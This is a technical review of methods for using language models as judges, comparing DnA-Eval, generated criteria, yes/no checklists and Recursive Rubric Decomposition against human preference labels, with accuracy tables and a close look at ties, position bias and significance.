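| LLMBar, Llama-2-13B | 29.8% | 33.9% | 34.2% | 33.9% |
| LLMBar, Mistral-7B | 32.9% | 43.3% | 39.2% | 27.6% |
| InstruSum, GPT-4 | 38.0% / 40.0% | 48.0% / 52.2% | 53.0% / 57.8% | 51.0% / 52.2% |
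| InstruSum, GPT-3.5 | 49.0% / 52.2% | 23.0% / 21.1% | 60.0% / 64.4% | 43.0% / 44.4% |
| InstruSum, Llama-2-13B | 53.0% / 58.9% | 47.0% / 52.2% | 60.0% / 66.7% | 48.0% / 53.3% |
| InstruSum, Mistral-7B | 17.0% / 11.1% | 30.0% / 33.3% | 25.0% / 21.1% | 11.0% / 3.3% |

On LLMBar, DnA-Eval improves GPT-4's result by 6.3 points over direct scoring, but having GPT-4 reason first gains 4.4 points with a single call. The 1.9-point difference amounts to six pairs out of 319, which is less than one standard error. With Mistral-7B, reasoning first scores higher than DnA-Eval on both test sets.

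The other three judges stay below 50% on LLMBar with every method, which is worse than chance. This is partly because Zeng and colleagues ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate pair in both orders and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. DnA-Eval reduces the weaker judges' errors on these pairs, but not enough to make them useful.

The gains on InstruSum are larger, at 15 points for GPT-4 and 11 for GPT-3.5 with ties counted. However, all 100 pairs compare a GPT-3.5 summary with a GPT-4 summary. Li and colleagues describe the two models as similar in ability, but InstruSum's raters gave GPT-4's summaries an average of 3.97 out of 5 and GPT-3.5's 2.90. A judge could therefore do well by recognising features typical of GPT-4's summaries, without checking them against the request. The human labels are also noisy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 for overall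 quality when the researchers converted the rankings into pairwise choices.

Mistral-7B's low scores on InstruSum probably come from ties. The percentages are consistent with 90 pairs in which people chose a winner and 10 that they judged to be ties. When Mistral-7B scored answers directly, it matched 10 of the 90 winners and 7 of the 10 ties, which suggests that it gave both answers the same score in most pairs.

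### Generated criteria followed by one verdict

Zeng and colleagues had already tried generated criteria on LLMBar in 2023. In their "self-generated metrics" method, the model writes up to three questions about an instruction, with the most important first. The judge then uses these questions to give a single verdict on the pair of answers, without scoring each question separately. For the instruction "Give three tips for staying healthy", GPT-4 wrote questions about whether the answer gives exactly three tips, whether they are relevant and beneficial, and whether it avoids adding anything else.

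This method falls between direct judging and DnA-Eval, since the judge has generated criteria but doesn't score the answers on them. Each figure below is GPT-4's average accuracy over both answer orders and the four subsets of adversarial pairs.

| What the GPT-4 judge receives or does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 73.1% |
| General rules | 80.8% |
| General rules, reasoning first | 76.6% |
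| General rules and generated criteria | 82.0% |
| General rules and its own answer as a reference | 82.6% |
| General rules, generated criteria and its own answer | 82.8% |

The general rules are the same for every pair. Under them, the judge first checks whether an answer carries out the instruction, and treats doing more or less than the instruction asks as a fault. Every run with generated criteria also included these rules, so the generated criteria should be assessed by comparing 80.8% with the rules alone to 82.0% with the criteria added. Most of the improvement over the plain verdict came from the rules, which are only a few fixed sentences.

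These averages give small subsets the same weight as large ones. When all 319 pairs count equally, the generated criteria raise accuracy from about 81.0% to 83.4%. They help when the wrong answer responds to a similar but different instruction, and in the largest such subset they raised accuracy from 78.7% to 83.2%. But accuracy fell from 77.7% to 73.4% where GPT-4 was told to write an unhelpful answer to the right instruction. Such answers may meet the obvious requirements for a good answer and still be useless.

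Other judges also gained little from the criteria, except GPT-3.5, which rose from 30.6% to 37.3%. Llama-2-70B and Google's PaLM 2 each gained about one point, and Falcon-180B lost about one.

Both research groups used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their results are roughly comparable. If all pairs count equally, the verdict-only prompt scores about 71.2%, close to the 70.8% that Li and colleagues report for direct scores. With the same weighting, the prompt with general rules scores about 81.0% using one call per order, while DnA-Eval scores 77.1% using five calls. The prompts differ in other ways, but separate scores and weights show no advantage here over a good set of instructions.

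The rules may account for part of DnA-Eval's gain. Li and colleagues based their prompt for writing criteria on LLMBar's, which includes two of the rules. If they kept those two, DnA-Eval had guidance that their direct judge appears to have lacked.

### Results with supplied criteria

| Test set and judge | Direct scores | Reasoning first | DnA-Eval | Merged by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, GPT-4 | 67.8% / 74.4% | 61.3% / 76.7% | 65.3% / 78.4% | 66.8% / 76.7% |
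| MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 | 58.0% / 71.8% | 58.0% / 71.4% | 59.8% / 74.8% | 59.8% / 73.1% |
| MT-Bench, Llama-2-13B | 53.8% / 71.4% | 54.3% / 72.1% | 56.3% / 74.8% | 55.0% / 73.1% |
| MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | 53.8% / 61.1% | 58.0% / 66.7% | 56.8% / 67.4% | 53.3% / 61.1% |
| FairEval, GPT-4 | 46.3% / 42.4% | 50.0% / 54.5% | 51.3% / 59.1% | 48.8% / 56.1% |
| FairEval, GPT-3.5 | 53.8% / 60.6% | 42.5% / 36.4% | 56.3% / 65.2% | 51.3% / 56.1% |
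| FairEval, Llama-2-13B | 46.3% / 56.1% | 43.8% / 53.0% | 46.3% / 56.1% | 41.3% / 50.0% |
| FairEval, Mistral-7B | 52.5% / 62.1% | 48.8% / 54.5% | 52.5% / 62.1% | 50.0% / 60.6% |

On MT-Bench, DnA-Eval lowers GPT-4's agreement with human raters from 67.8% to 65.3% with ties counted and raises it from 74.4% to 78.4% without them. Both changes can happen because weighted totals such as 8.05 and 7.80 are rarely equal, so the judge picks more winners and matches fewer human ties. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 sometimes detects real differences that the human raters missed. That may be true of some pairs, but a method that almost never declares a tie would produce the same pattern.

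The paper's headline gain of 39.6% comes from FairEval, where GPT-4's agreement with human judgments, leaving out ties, rose from 42.4% to 59.1%. That is an increase of 16.7 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with 66 pairs that had a human-chosen winner and 14 that humans judged to be ties. On those counts, GPT-4 matched 28 winners and 9 ties when it scored answers directly, and 39 winners and 2 ties with DnA-Eval. The 11 additional winners and 7 fewer ties make a net improvement of 4 pairs out of 80.

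DnA-Eval does not swap the order of the answers, which matters most on FairEval. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 changed its verdict on 37 of the 80 pairs in this test set when the answers were swapped. They asked it to explain before scoring, took six samples per pair, three in each order, and averaged the scores. Agreement rose from 52.7% to 62.5% with ties counted. DnA-Eval reached 51.3% with a similar number of calls. The GPT-4 versions may differ, but on these questions, averaging over answer orders seems to have been a better use of the calls than scoring separate criteria.

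On FairEval, DnA-Eval and direct scoring give identical results for the two open-weight judges. Li and colleagues suspect that FairEval was in these models' training data.

Because the test sets are small, the researchers repeated the experiments with two other random seeds. They report significant gains over direct scores in 13 of the 16 combinations of judge and test set. The exceptions are GPT-3.5 on LLMBar and the two open-weight models on FairEval. If the repeats used the same questions, the significance tests show that the gains recur on those questions, but not that they would carry over to new ones.

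### Merging by code or by prompt

In *CoAScore*, Gong and Mao (2023) introduced Chain-of-Aspects, the prompted merge that Li and colleagues use for comparison. The method rates one text at a time. ChatGPT lists 5, 10 or 20 qualities related to the one it is rating, such as logical flow for coherence, and scores the text on all of them in a single call. It then uses these scores to give the final rating.

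In nearly every comparison in DnA-Eval, agreement was higher when code merged the scores than when the model was prompted to merge them. The exceptions were on MT-Bench with ties counted, where GPT-3.5 did equally well with both methods and GPT-4 did better merging the scores itself (66.8% against 65.3%). The two methods never differed by more than 6 points for GPT-4, but GPT-3.5's agreement on InstruSum was 17 points lower when it merged the scores itself.

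Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the models' weak arithmetic. Ties are another likely cause. If a judge gives overall scores in whole numbers, 8.05 and 7.80 both become 8 and the answers tie. Mistral-7B's result on InstruSum fits this explanation. With the prompted merge, the model agreed with humans on only 3 of the 90 pairs where they chose a winner, but on 8 of the 10 they called ties.

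On 1,000 machine-written stories, Gong and Mao found that the prompt did slightly better than a plain average of the same scores.

| Number of related qualities | Plain average | Merged by prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.315 | 0.316 |
| 10 | 0.410 | 0.414 |
| 20 | 0.401 | 0.411 |

The figures are rank correlations with human ratings, and direct rating scored 0.360. The merging method made almost no difference, but using 10 qualities instead of 5 moved the result from below direct rating to above it. Coarse final scores may also do less harm here, because they only slightly lower a rank correlation over 1,000 stories, whereas in a pairwise comparison every unwanted tie counts as a mismatch.

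DnA-Eval's comparison also changes two things at once. One version combines the scores in code using explicit weights, while the other prompts the judge to merge them using its own weighting. Li and colleagues didn't test code with equal weights, so their results can't show how much the weights contributed.

### What people thought of the criteria and weights

Li and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to rate each set of generated criteria from 1 to 5 for relevance, clarity and comprehensiveness, covering 50 questions from each test set. Every model's criteria averaged above 4.6 on all three qualities. GPT-3.5's criteria had the highest ratings for relevance (4.95) and clarity (4.93), and Llama-2-13B's had the lowest on all three.

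These ratings are a poor guide to how well the judge performs. GPT-3.5's criteria were rated highly, but using them it picked the right answer on only a third of the LLMBar pairs. Llama-2-13B had the lowest-rated criteria but the highest agreement on InstruSum. Crowdworkers can tell whether a criterion is sensible and clear, but a judge may still apply it wrongly, or both answers may meet it.

The weights vary with the task, at least for the stronger models. GPT-4 gave creativity an average weight of 19.9% for writing and 6.4% for mathematics, and gave accuracy 17.7% for writing and 29.4% for mathematics. Llama-2-13B hardly distinguished between the two tasks and gave accuracy slightly less weight in mathematics than in writing. Its percentages often didn't add up to 100, and its average weights for roleplay questions added up to about 144. The incorrect totals don't affect the verdict, because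 the same weights multiply both answers' scores.

Even with GPT-4's weights, a correct solution can lose. Accuracy gets 29.4% of the weight, so an answer that scores five points lower on accuracy can still win if it averages about 2.1 points higher on the other criteria. In a plain sum, it would need to average just over one point higher.

Li and colleagues also had crowdworkers weight the criteria, then ranked the criteria by weight and compared the models' rankings with people's. They used Kendall's tau distance, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of criteria in opposite order. On MT-Bench and LLMBar, the models' rankings differed more from people's than people's rankings differed from each other. On InstruSum, three of the four models' rankings were closer to people's than people's were to each other, and the same was true of GPT-3.5's on FairEval. On average, GPT-3.5's rankings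 were closest to people's and Mistral-7B's were furthest away.

### Later tests of weights alone

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, changed only the weights while keeping the criteria and the yes/no verdicts on them fixed, a comparison that DnA-Eval lacks. GPT-4.1 supplied the weights, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite decided whether each answer met each criterion. With "direct weights", GPT-4.1 weights all the criteria in one response, much as the judge does in DnA-Eval.

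| Test set | Equal weights | Direct weights | Weights from pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

Direct weights change accuracy by less than one point in either direction. If the same holds for the 2023 judges, most of DnA-Eval's gains came from something other than its weights.

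The last column shows Yang and colleagues' proposed method. GPT-4.1 compares two criteria at a time, in both orders, and decides which matters more for the question. The winner should have α times the weight of the other, where α is a fixed number. With α = 2, if the first of three criteria beats both others and those two tie, the weights are 50%, 25% and 25%. When the comparisons contradict one another, the model reconsiders them once, and the principal eigenvector of the comparison matrix gives the best compromise.

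These weights improve accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points over equal weights, but the researchers chose α and the threshold for reconsidering separately for each test set, which may exaggerate the improvement. The weighting also takes a lot of computation, since ten criteria require 90 comparisons for every question. The weights depend only on the question, so the same weights can be used for any number of answers to it.

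In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) also kept the criteria and their scores fixed, in a sample of 1,500 cases with human-written criteria. They started with importance weights proposed by a model, and this baseline had an accuracy of 73.2% with one judge and 73.0% with another. They then tried merging related criteria in groups and using weights that correct for correlated criteria. The best of these alternatives gained 0.27 points over the baseline, and the others lost between 0.6 and 1.67.

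Qian and colleagues also compared direct judging with judging by criteria written from the question alone, as in DnA-Eval. The criteria raised accuracy on three of six test sets and lowered it on the other three. Accuracy rose most on RewardBench's hard chat questions, from 58.1% to 64.5%, but fell from 87.2% to 82.4% on its ordinary chat questions.

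## Generated checklists: for every question or only for some

A judge that scores accuracy from 1 to 5 must decide what separates a 3 from a 4, and another judge may decide differently. A checklist replaces the scale with yes/no questions, such as whether a letter is about 250 words long. Chen and colleagues describe yes/no checks as a response to the subjectivity of graded scales. People can write the questions, as in HealthBench, a medical test set with 48,562 criteria from physicians. A language model can also write a new list for every instruction.

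### From yes/no answers to a pass rate

The model reads the instruction and writes yes-or-no questions for which "yes" always means success. The judge then reads one answer and responds to each question. The pass rate is the number of "yes" responses divided by the number of questions. If the questions have weights, the pass rate is the weight of the questions that got a "yes" divided by the total weight.

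Suppose a user asks an assistant to make an email requesting a day off sound more professional. Here is a possible checklist, with invented results for two answers:

| Question | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional throughout? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the email request the day off and give the date? | Yes | No |
| Does the subject line fit the request? | No | Yes |
| Does the email mention that the day's work is already done? | Yes | Yes |
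| Pass rate | 75% | 75% |

The answers tie, although B's missing date is a more serious fault than A's incorrect subject line. Weighting the questions 30, 40, 10 and 20 would break the tie, giving A 90% and B 60%. But if A had a correct subject line and B included the date, both would score 100% under any weights. No question covers style, so they would tie even if one email were graceful and the other stilted.

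Two answers often tie when the checklist is short. If each answer independently has a 75% chance of passing each question, they tie 32% of the time with four questions and 23% of the time with eight.

Unlike pairwise comparison, scoring one answer at a time gives the judge no first position to favour. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, a software library that implements ten published checklist methods, tried this on 100 answer pairs with known preferences. GPT-5 mini wrote a checklist for each instruction and GPT-5 applied it. The preferred answer had the higher pass rate in 75 pairs and the lower one in 10, and 15 pairs tied. The checklist scores clearly reflect something people care about. However, Zhou and Tan didn't have GPT-5 judge the same pairs directly, so the result can't show whether the checklists improved its verdicts.

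The checklist method in that test follows TICK, which Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *TICKing All the Boxes*. TICK prompts the model to analyse the instruction and then write two to eight precise questions, which can cover explicit requirements as well as generally sensible ones. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, cite TICK as evidence that generated checklists bring judges closer to human ratings, but point out that earlier work had not investigated when a judge needs one.

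Some qualities may also be easier to split into yes/no questions than others. NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions* summarises tests of BinEval, another checklist method, on news summaries. With Claude as the judge, BinEval tracked human ratings of factual consistency better than G-Eval did with GPT-4, but G-Eval was better on relevance. Because the two methods used different judges, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the questions.

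### A first test against no checklist

Furuhashi and colleagues had already published a smaller study in Japanese in March 2025, *生成系タスクの自動評価においてチェックリストの使用は有効なのか？* ("Is the use of checklists effective in the automatic evaluation of generative tasks?"; 古橋, 中山 and colleagues, 2025). They used 885 answer pairs in eight sets. Five of the sets make up LLMBar. Four of these are adversarial, and the fifth, called Natural, comes from ordinary preference data. The other three sets are older test sets, including MT-Bench and FairEval, with ties removed.

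GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote six kinds of checklist, and three judges applied them, for a total of 288 combinations of checklist type, writer, judge and test set. Accuracy was higher with a checklist than without one in only 65 of these (22.6%). Claude wrote the checklists in 41 of the 65 and GPT-4o in 24, so the choice of writer seems to matter as well as the choice of judge.

Checklists lowered accuracy almost every time on Natural, the test set where the judges did best without them. They raised it almost every time on Neighbor, an adversarial set in which the wrong answer responds to a similar but different instruction. In the best case, accuracy there rose from 51% to 73%. Zeng and colleagues had also found that generated criteria helped GPT-4 on pairs of this kind. A checklist drawn from the instruction gives the judge something to check when a fluent answer doesn't do what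 was asked.

### Six ways to write a checklist

The later study, published in November 2025, uses the same 885 pairs for pairwise comparison and adds a test of direct scoring, in which the judge rates one answer from 1 to 5. This test uses 250 answers, five for each of 50 instructions, from InFoBench, a set of instructions with detailed requirements. Three experts rated every answer. GPT-4o writes all the checklists, using six methods.

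| Method | What changes | Average questions per list (pairwise) | Judges for which it did best: pairwise | Judges for which it did best: direct scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Precise yes/no questions on the essential requirements | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Specify | The writer also considers possible answers | 5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Half length | Half as many questions as the baseline | 2.3 | 1 (joint) | 1 |
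| Longer | One and a half times as many | 7.0 | 1 (joint) | 2 |
| Self-refine | The writer rates its baseline list and revises it | 4.6 | 2 | 3 |
| Ticking | TICK's prompt, without its examples | 4.9 | 3 | 0 |

No method wins throughout. For one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, lists of about two questions and lists of about seven were joint best in pairwise comparison. (One entry is doubtful, since the published results name the longer lists as both best and worst for Gemma-2-27B in direct scoring.)

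Specify differs from the rest because its questions can contain the solution. For a request to differentiate 2x² + 5x, one baseline question is whether the answer applies the power rule correctly, while one Specify question is whether the result is 4x + 5. This gives a weak judge a reference answer to compare with, but if GPT-4o gets the solution wrong, correct answers will lose marks.

The eight judges are GPT-4o and seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Without a checklist, the judge explains its reasoning and then gives a verdict. With one, it marks every question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" in a single response and then gives an overall verdict. The study doesn't use the pass rate, so a judge can prefer an answer that meets fewer criteria.

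Each judge evaluates every case ten times directly and ten times with a checklist. For pairs, each set of ten is split evenly between the two answer orders. Because both methods get the same number of samples, extra calls can't explain a difference between them, unlike in DnA-Eval.

In pairwise comparison, six of the eight judges did worse with no checklist than with any of the six kinds of checklist. If all seven options were equally good, about one judge would be expected to do worst without a checklist. The exceptions were GPT-4o, which did worst with self-refined lists, and Qwen2.5-7B, which did worst with half-length ones. Furuhashi and colleagues describe the gains for small judges as slight, and suggest that these models may already judge answers on many of the same points without a list.

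This result is more favourable to checklists than the March study, but the two don't necessarily conflict. The March count gives each test set equal weight, so a large gain on Neighbor counts no more than a small loss on Natural. The later ranking uses accuracy across the whole collection, so a large gain on one set can outweigh several small losses. The later study also changed the prompts and took a majority vote over ten runs.

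In direct scoring, each of the eight judges did better with at least one kind of checklist than with none, and worse with at least one other kind. Chance variation among seven equally good options would produce roughly the same pattern, so this is weak evidence that the right kind of checklist would help.

### Using a checklist only when the judge is inconsistent

Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that a judge needs a checklist only when its verdicts are inconsistent. For each pair of answers, they counted how many of the ten direct judgements favoured the less popular answer. If seven votes went to answer 1 and three to answer 2, the count was 3. The judge used a checklist when the count was at least k, and the researchers tried every k from 1 to 5.

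Let s be the share of pairs that the rule selects, d the accuracy of direct judging on those pairs, and c the accuracy with checklists on the same pairs. Then

accuracy with selective use = accuracy without checklists + s(c − d).

When k is 5, the rule selects only pairs with a five–five split. The labels include no ties, so the study counts such a split as half right, and d is exactly 0.5. The checklist then helps if it is right on more than half of these pairs. At lower thresholds, it has to do better than a majority that may well be right.

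The rule also catches position bias. Each order has five runs, so a judge that always prefers the first answer will split its votes five–five. But the rule misses mistakes the judge makes consistently. If the judge chooses the fluent wrong answer in one of LLMBar's adversarial pairs in all ten runs, x is 0 and the judge is never given the checklist.

In pairwise comparison, several judges did better with checklists for only some pairs than with checklists for every pair or none. Furuhashi and colleagues tested the differences by resampling the data 1,000 times. This table shows how many of the six kinds of checklist gave a statistically significant difference for each judge.

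| Judge | Pairwise comparison | Direct scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Ministral-8B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Total | 20 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The 20 significant results are well above the two or three that chance alone would produce in 48 independent tests at the 95% level, but these tests aren't independent because they all use the same pairs. The description of the test doesn't specify the threshold k or whether the baseline was no checklists or checklists for every pair. If the best threshold was picked using the same data, the gains would look larger than they would on new questions.

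The gains are reliable for GPT-4o and two of the smallest judges but not for Gemma-2-27B or Mistral-Small-24B, so they don't follow model size. A developer would have to test the rule on the judge they plan to use.

For direct scoring, the rule uses the standard deviation of the ten ratings, with thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. Selective use often did no better than the two alternatives, and sometimes did worse. The human ratings may partly explain this, because the experts' scores correlated at only 0.353 on the easier instructions and 0.519 on the harder ones. With 250 answers, a small improvement would also be hard to detect. Another problem is that consistent ratings can be wrong. A judge that gives every answer a 4 has a standard deviation of zero, so the rule would never select a checklist.

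Selective use doesn't save computation in this design. Using a checklist for every pair takes 11 calls per pair, one to write the checklist and ten to apply it. The selective method makes ten direct judgements for every pair and another 11 calls for each pair it selects, so it takes more calls in total if it selects more than one pair in 11. Later researchers have instead trained judges to reject bad criteria, which can work even when the direct verdicts are unanimous.

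### Which questions help and which do harm

To find out which questions bring the judge closer to people, Furuhashi and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran the judge again. They did this only with Qwen2.5-7B, their smallest judge, and only for checklists that had clearly moved its scores towards or away from the human score. For each question they computed

|human score − score with the full list| − |human score − score without this question|.

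A positive result means the judge's judgments were closer to people's when the question was left out, so the question was harmful. In checklists that made the judge worse, 42.0% of questions on the pairwise data and 40.7% on InFoBench were harmful by this measure. In checklists that made it better, 53.5% of the pairwise questions were helpful, as were all 56 on InFoBench.

Most of these effects are tiny. On the pairwise data, the judge votes either 1 or 2, so changing one vote in ten moves the average by 0.1, and removing a question usually moved it by no more than that. Ten new votes with the same checklist could differ by as much. Selection may also explain part of the 56 out of 56, because checklists chosen for unusually good results tend to do worse on any rerun, whichever question is missing.

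In one example from the study, the request was to make an email about a day off more professional. A question about whether the subject line suits the email helped in the baseline, half-length and self-refined lists, but the same question, in the same words, did harm in the list from TICK's prompt. Whether a question helps therefore depends on the rest of the list, or on chance, as well as on the question itself.

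The researchers then read the 204 questions with the largest harmful effects and found 177 of them (87%) reasonable for the instruction. On InFoBench, they also compared the generated questions with criteria that people had written. Of 102 harmful questions, 75 (74%) matched a human-written criterion, compared with 29 of the 56 helpful ones (52%). A match with a human-written criterion therefore did not indicate that a question would bring the judge closer to human scores.

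Furuhashi and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the human ratings are inconsistent. If people consider a criterion important enough to write down but don't reflect it in their scores, the scores may be wrong. The low correlations between InFoBench's experts support this reading. The pairwise data fit it less well. The researchers found 85 of the 102 harmful questions there reasonable, even though experts had agreed on 94% of LLMBar's original labels. Those labels cover a little under half of the 885 pairs, though, and the rest come from older test sets with noisier judgements.

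The ratings could also be sound and the criterion unimportant. A suitable subject line is a sensible thing to ask for, but few people would choose between two emails on that basis. If the better email has the weaker subject line, the question draws the judge's attention to the one point on which it loses. The problem would then be that this point counts too much in the verdict. More careful human ratings, which the study didn't collect, could help to decide between the two explanations. They should move towards the checklist if the original raters were inconsistent, and stay where they are if the criterion matters little.

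A judge can also apply a good criterion badly. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three language models with expert annotators on individual criteria. When the experts found that an answer violated a criterion, the models agreed 89–98% of the time, but the models were stricter than the experts about when an answer met one. This was likely because some answers met a criterion only in part but had to be marked yes or no.

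### Newer judges and reproducible rankings

Yes/no criteria can make judges agree more with one another, whether or not they improve agreement with people. In an early example, *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reported that checklists raised average agreement between different judge models by 0.45. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect with newer models on 1,000 real conversations in Portuguese between Brazilian users and chatbots.

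GPT-5.2 was shown answers from three strong models and wrote an average of 12.9 yes/no criteria per conversation. Three judges, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-4, then scored answers from 16 models. Each judge marked all the criteria for an answer in one call, and each model's score was its pass rate over the whole test. The comparison method, from an earlier benchmark called WildBench, also shows the judge a checklist but asks for a single score from 1 to 10. The experiment therefore mainly compares separate yes/no verdicts with an overall score, and provides little evidence about whether having criteria helps.

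| Method | Models with the same rank, least similar pair of judges | Average rank correlation between judges | Average gap between neighbouring models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 7 of 16 | 0.986 | 2.24 points |
| Pass rate, all criteria | 14 of 16 | 0.998 | 2.22 points |
| Pass rate, filtered criteria | 16 of 16 | 1.000 | 3.26 points |

When the judges gave overall scores, Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while the other two ranked GPT-5.2 first. With filtered criteria, all three produced the same ranking, with GPT-5.2 first. A developer using filtered criteria can therefore choose the cheapest judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which costs about $2.10 for each new model.

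Most of the improvement came before filtering. The filters removed 34.9% of the criteria, including those that all models passed or all failed, those whose verdicts changed between repeated runs, and those that the top two models failed but the bottom one passed. Malaquias Junior and colleagues chose which criteria to remove using the same three judges and 16 models as in the final ranking, so the last gain from filtering, which made agreement perfect, may not carry over to other models.

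The gaps between models widened largely because there were fewer criteria. Criteria that every model passes or every model fails don't affect how many more criteria one model passes than another, but they increase the total used to calculate the pass rate, which makes the gaps smaller. Going from 12,920 criteria to 8,408 would widen every gap by 54% if none of the removed criteria separated the models. The actual increase was 47%.

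*Prosa* measures agreement only among judges and leaves a comparison with human ratings to future work. All three judges used the same criteria, written by GPT-5.2, so any bias in its choice of criteria would affect their rankings in the same way and wouldn't show up as disagreement. GPT-5.2 came first in the final ranking. It may well have given the best answers, since two of the three judges had also put it first when they gave overall scores, but only human ratings could show whether its own criteria favoured it.

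## Recursive Rubric Decomposition: why generated criteria can lower accuracy and how filtering helps

In the earlier experiments, generated criteria sometimes lowered a judge's accuracy, but usually by only a few points. Shen, Qiu and colleagues at Meta (2026) report a much larger loss in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it scored answers on criteria it had written from the question alone. They developed Recursive Rubric Decomposition to prevent such losses. It splits broad criteria into narrower ones, removes those that look misleading or redundant, and weights the rest to account for overlap.

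They tested two judges, each of which wrote its own criteria.

| How the judge decides | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| By criteria written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| By criteria written after reading sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |

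The sample answers are eight other answers to the same question, not the two that the judge compares.

JudgeBench labels show which answer is correct, while PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) labels show which answer people preferred. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built PPE in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* to test the models that supply rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its preference data come from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The set has 16,038 votes from 6,120 people, but the accuracy measure leaves out ties, which is probably why Shen and colleagues count only about 10,200 pairs.

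On human preferences (PPE), both judges were less accurate with either simple kind of criteria than when judging directly. With criteria written after reading sample answers, the losses were only 1.0 and 2.4 points, but PPE is large enough to detect them, with a standard error of about half a point for each figure. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs, the standard error is about 2.7 points. The only gain in the table is GPT-4o's 11.2 points on JudgeBench, with criteria written after reading sample answers.

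### How ties could explain the drop

Judging with criteria written from the question alone gave accuracy on JudgeBench well below the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers. One possible reason is that the two answers can tie. The judge scores each answer separately, with a yes or no for every criterion, and an answer wins only if its total is strictly higher. Shen and colleagues give no rule for equal totals.

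Short checklists often produce ties, which may be especially common on JudgeBench, where the same model wrote both answers. If a quarter of pairs tied and every tie counted as an error, giving half credit for ties instead would raise GPT-4o's accuracy from 42.9% to 55.4% on JudgeBench and from 55.2% to 67.7% on PPE, about level with direct judging. The whole drop could therefore come from how ties are scored.

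The published figures don't settle how Recursive Rubric Decomposition scored ties. Most of the JudgeBench percentages match a whole number of pairs out of 350, but some, including the best result of 73.3%, do not. Half credit for ties or averaging over several runs could explain the exceptions. Later researchers have been more explicit about ties. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which uses Recursive Rubric Decomposition as a baseline, gives them half credit, and in one experiment Qian and colleagues had the judge break them.

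Scoring by criteria can also lower accuracy on pairs that don't tie. *SESSE* (2026) describes a judge that compares answers by counting votes on criteria from a bank built in advance. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, the votes tied 21.3% of the time with a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and 2.6% and 3.5% of the time with two Gemini models. On the remaining pairs, the three models were right 66.3%, 82.0% and 93.3% of the time when counting votes, and 69.8%, 88.0% and 94.5% of the time when judging directly.

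### A judge that doesn't see the question

The scoring prompt may also have contributed to the drop. In Branch-Solve-Merge, the prompt for scoring each criterion includes the user's question. Shen and colleagues' prompt contains only one answer and one criterion, and it tells the judge not to use outside knowledge, so the judge can check whether an answer mentions something but often can't check whether the answer is right.

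In one JudgeBench question, a student falsely accuses a former roommate of theft, and the roommate sues for malicious prosecution. The issue is whether the court may hear evidence of the student's reputation for dishonesty. One of the initial criteria was "Correctly considers the legal elements required to prove malicious prosecution." A judge that follows its prompt can't use its own knowledge of the law, so it can't apply this criterion. The final list names the elements, such as malice and the absence of probable cause, so the judge can look for them in the text.

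Another final criterion, that character evidence is admissible when character is an essential element of a claim, closely matches one of the ten answer options. The prompt for writing criteria forbids answering the question directly, but it also requires each criterion to contain all the information needed to apply it. As an example of a good criterion, it gives one that names Ottawa as the capital of Canada. A factual criterion can hardly meet both requirements, and in practice the criteria can reveal an answer to the judge.

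This helps explain why sample answers made such a difference on JudgeBench. They give the writer facts to put into the criteria and show where answers to the question differ.

### Criteria as weak votes

Shen and colleagues base their method on a simple theory that treats each criterion as a weak vote. Let Y be +1 if answer A is better and −1 if answer B is better. Criterion k's verdict is μₖY plus noise that averages zero, where μₖ is the criterion's edge. If a criterion always picks a side and is right with probability p, its edge is 2p − 1, so guessing has an edge of 0.

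The merged verdict is a weighted sum of these votes. If the noise has no extreme values, the theory gives

probability of a wrong verdict ≤ exp(−½ (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw)).

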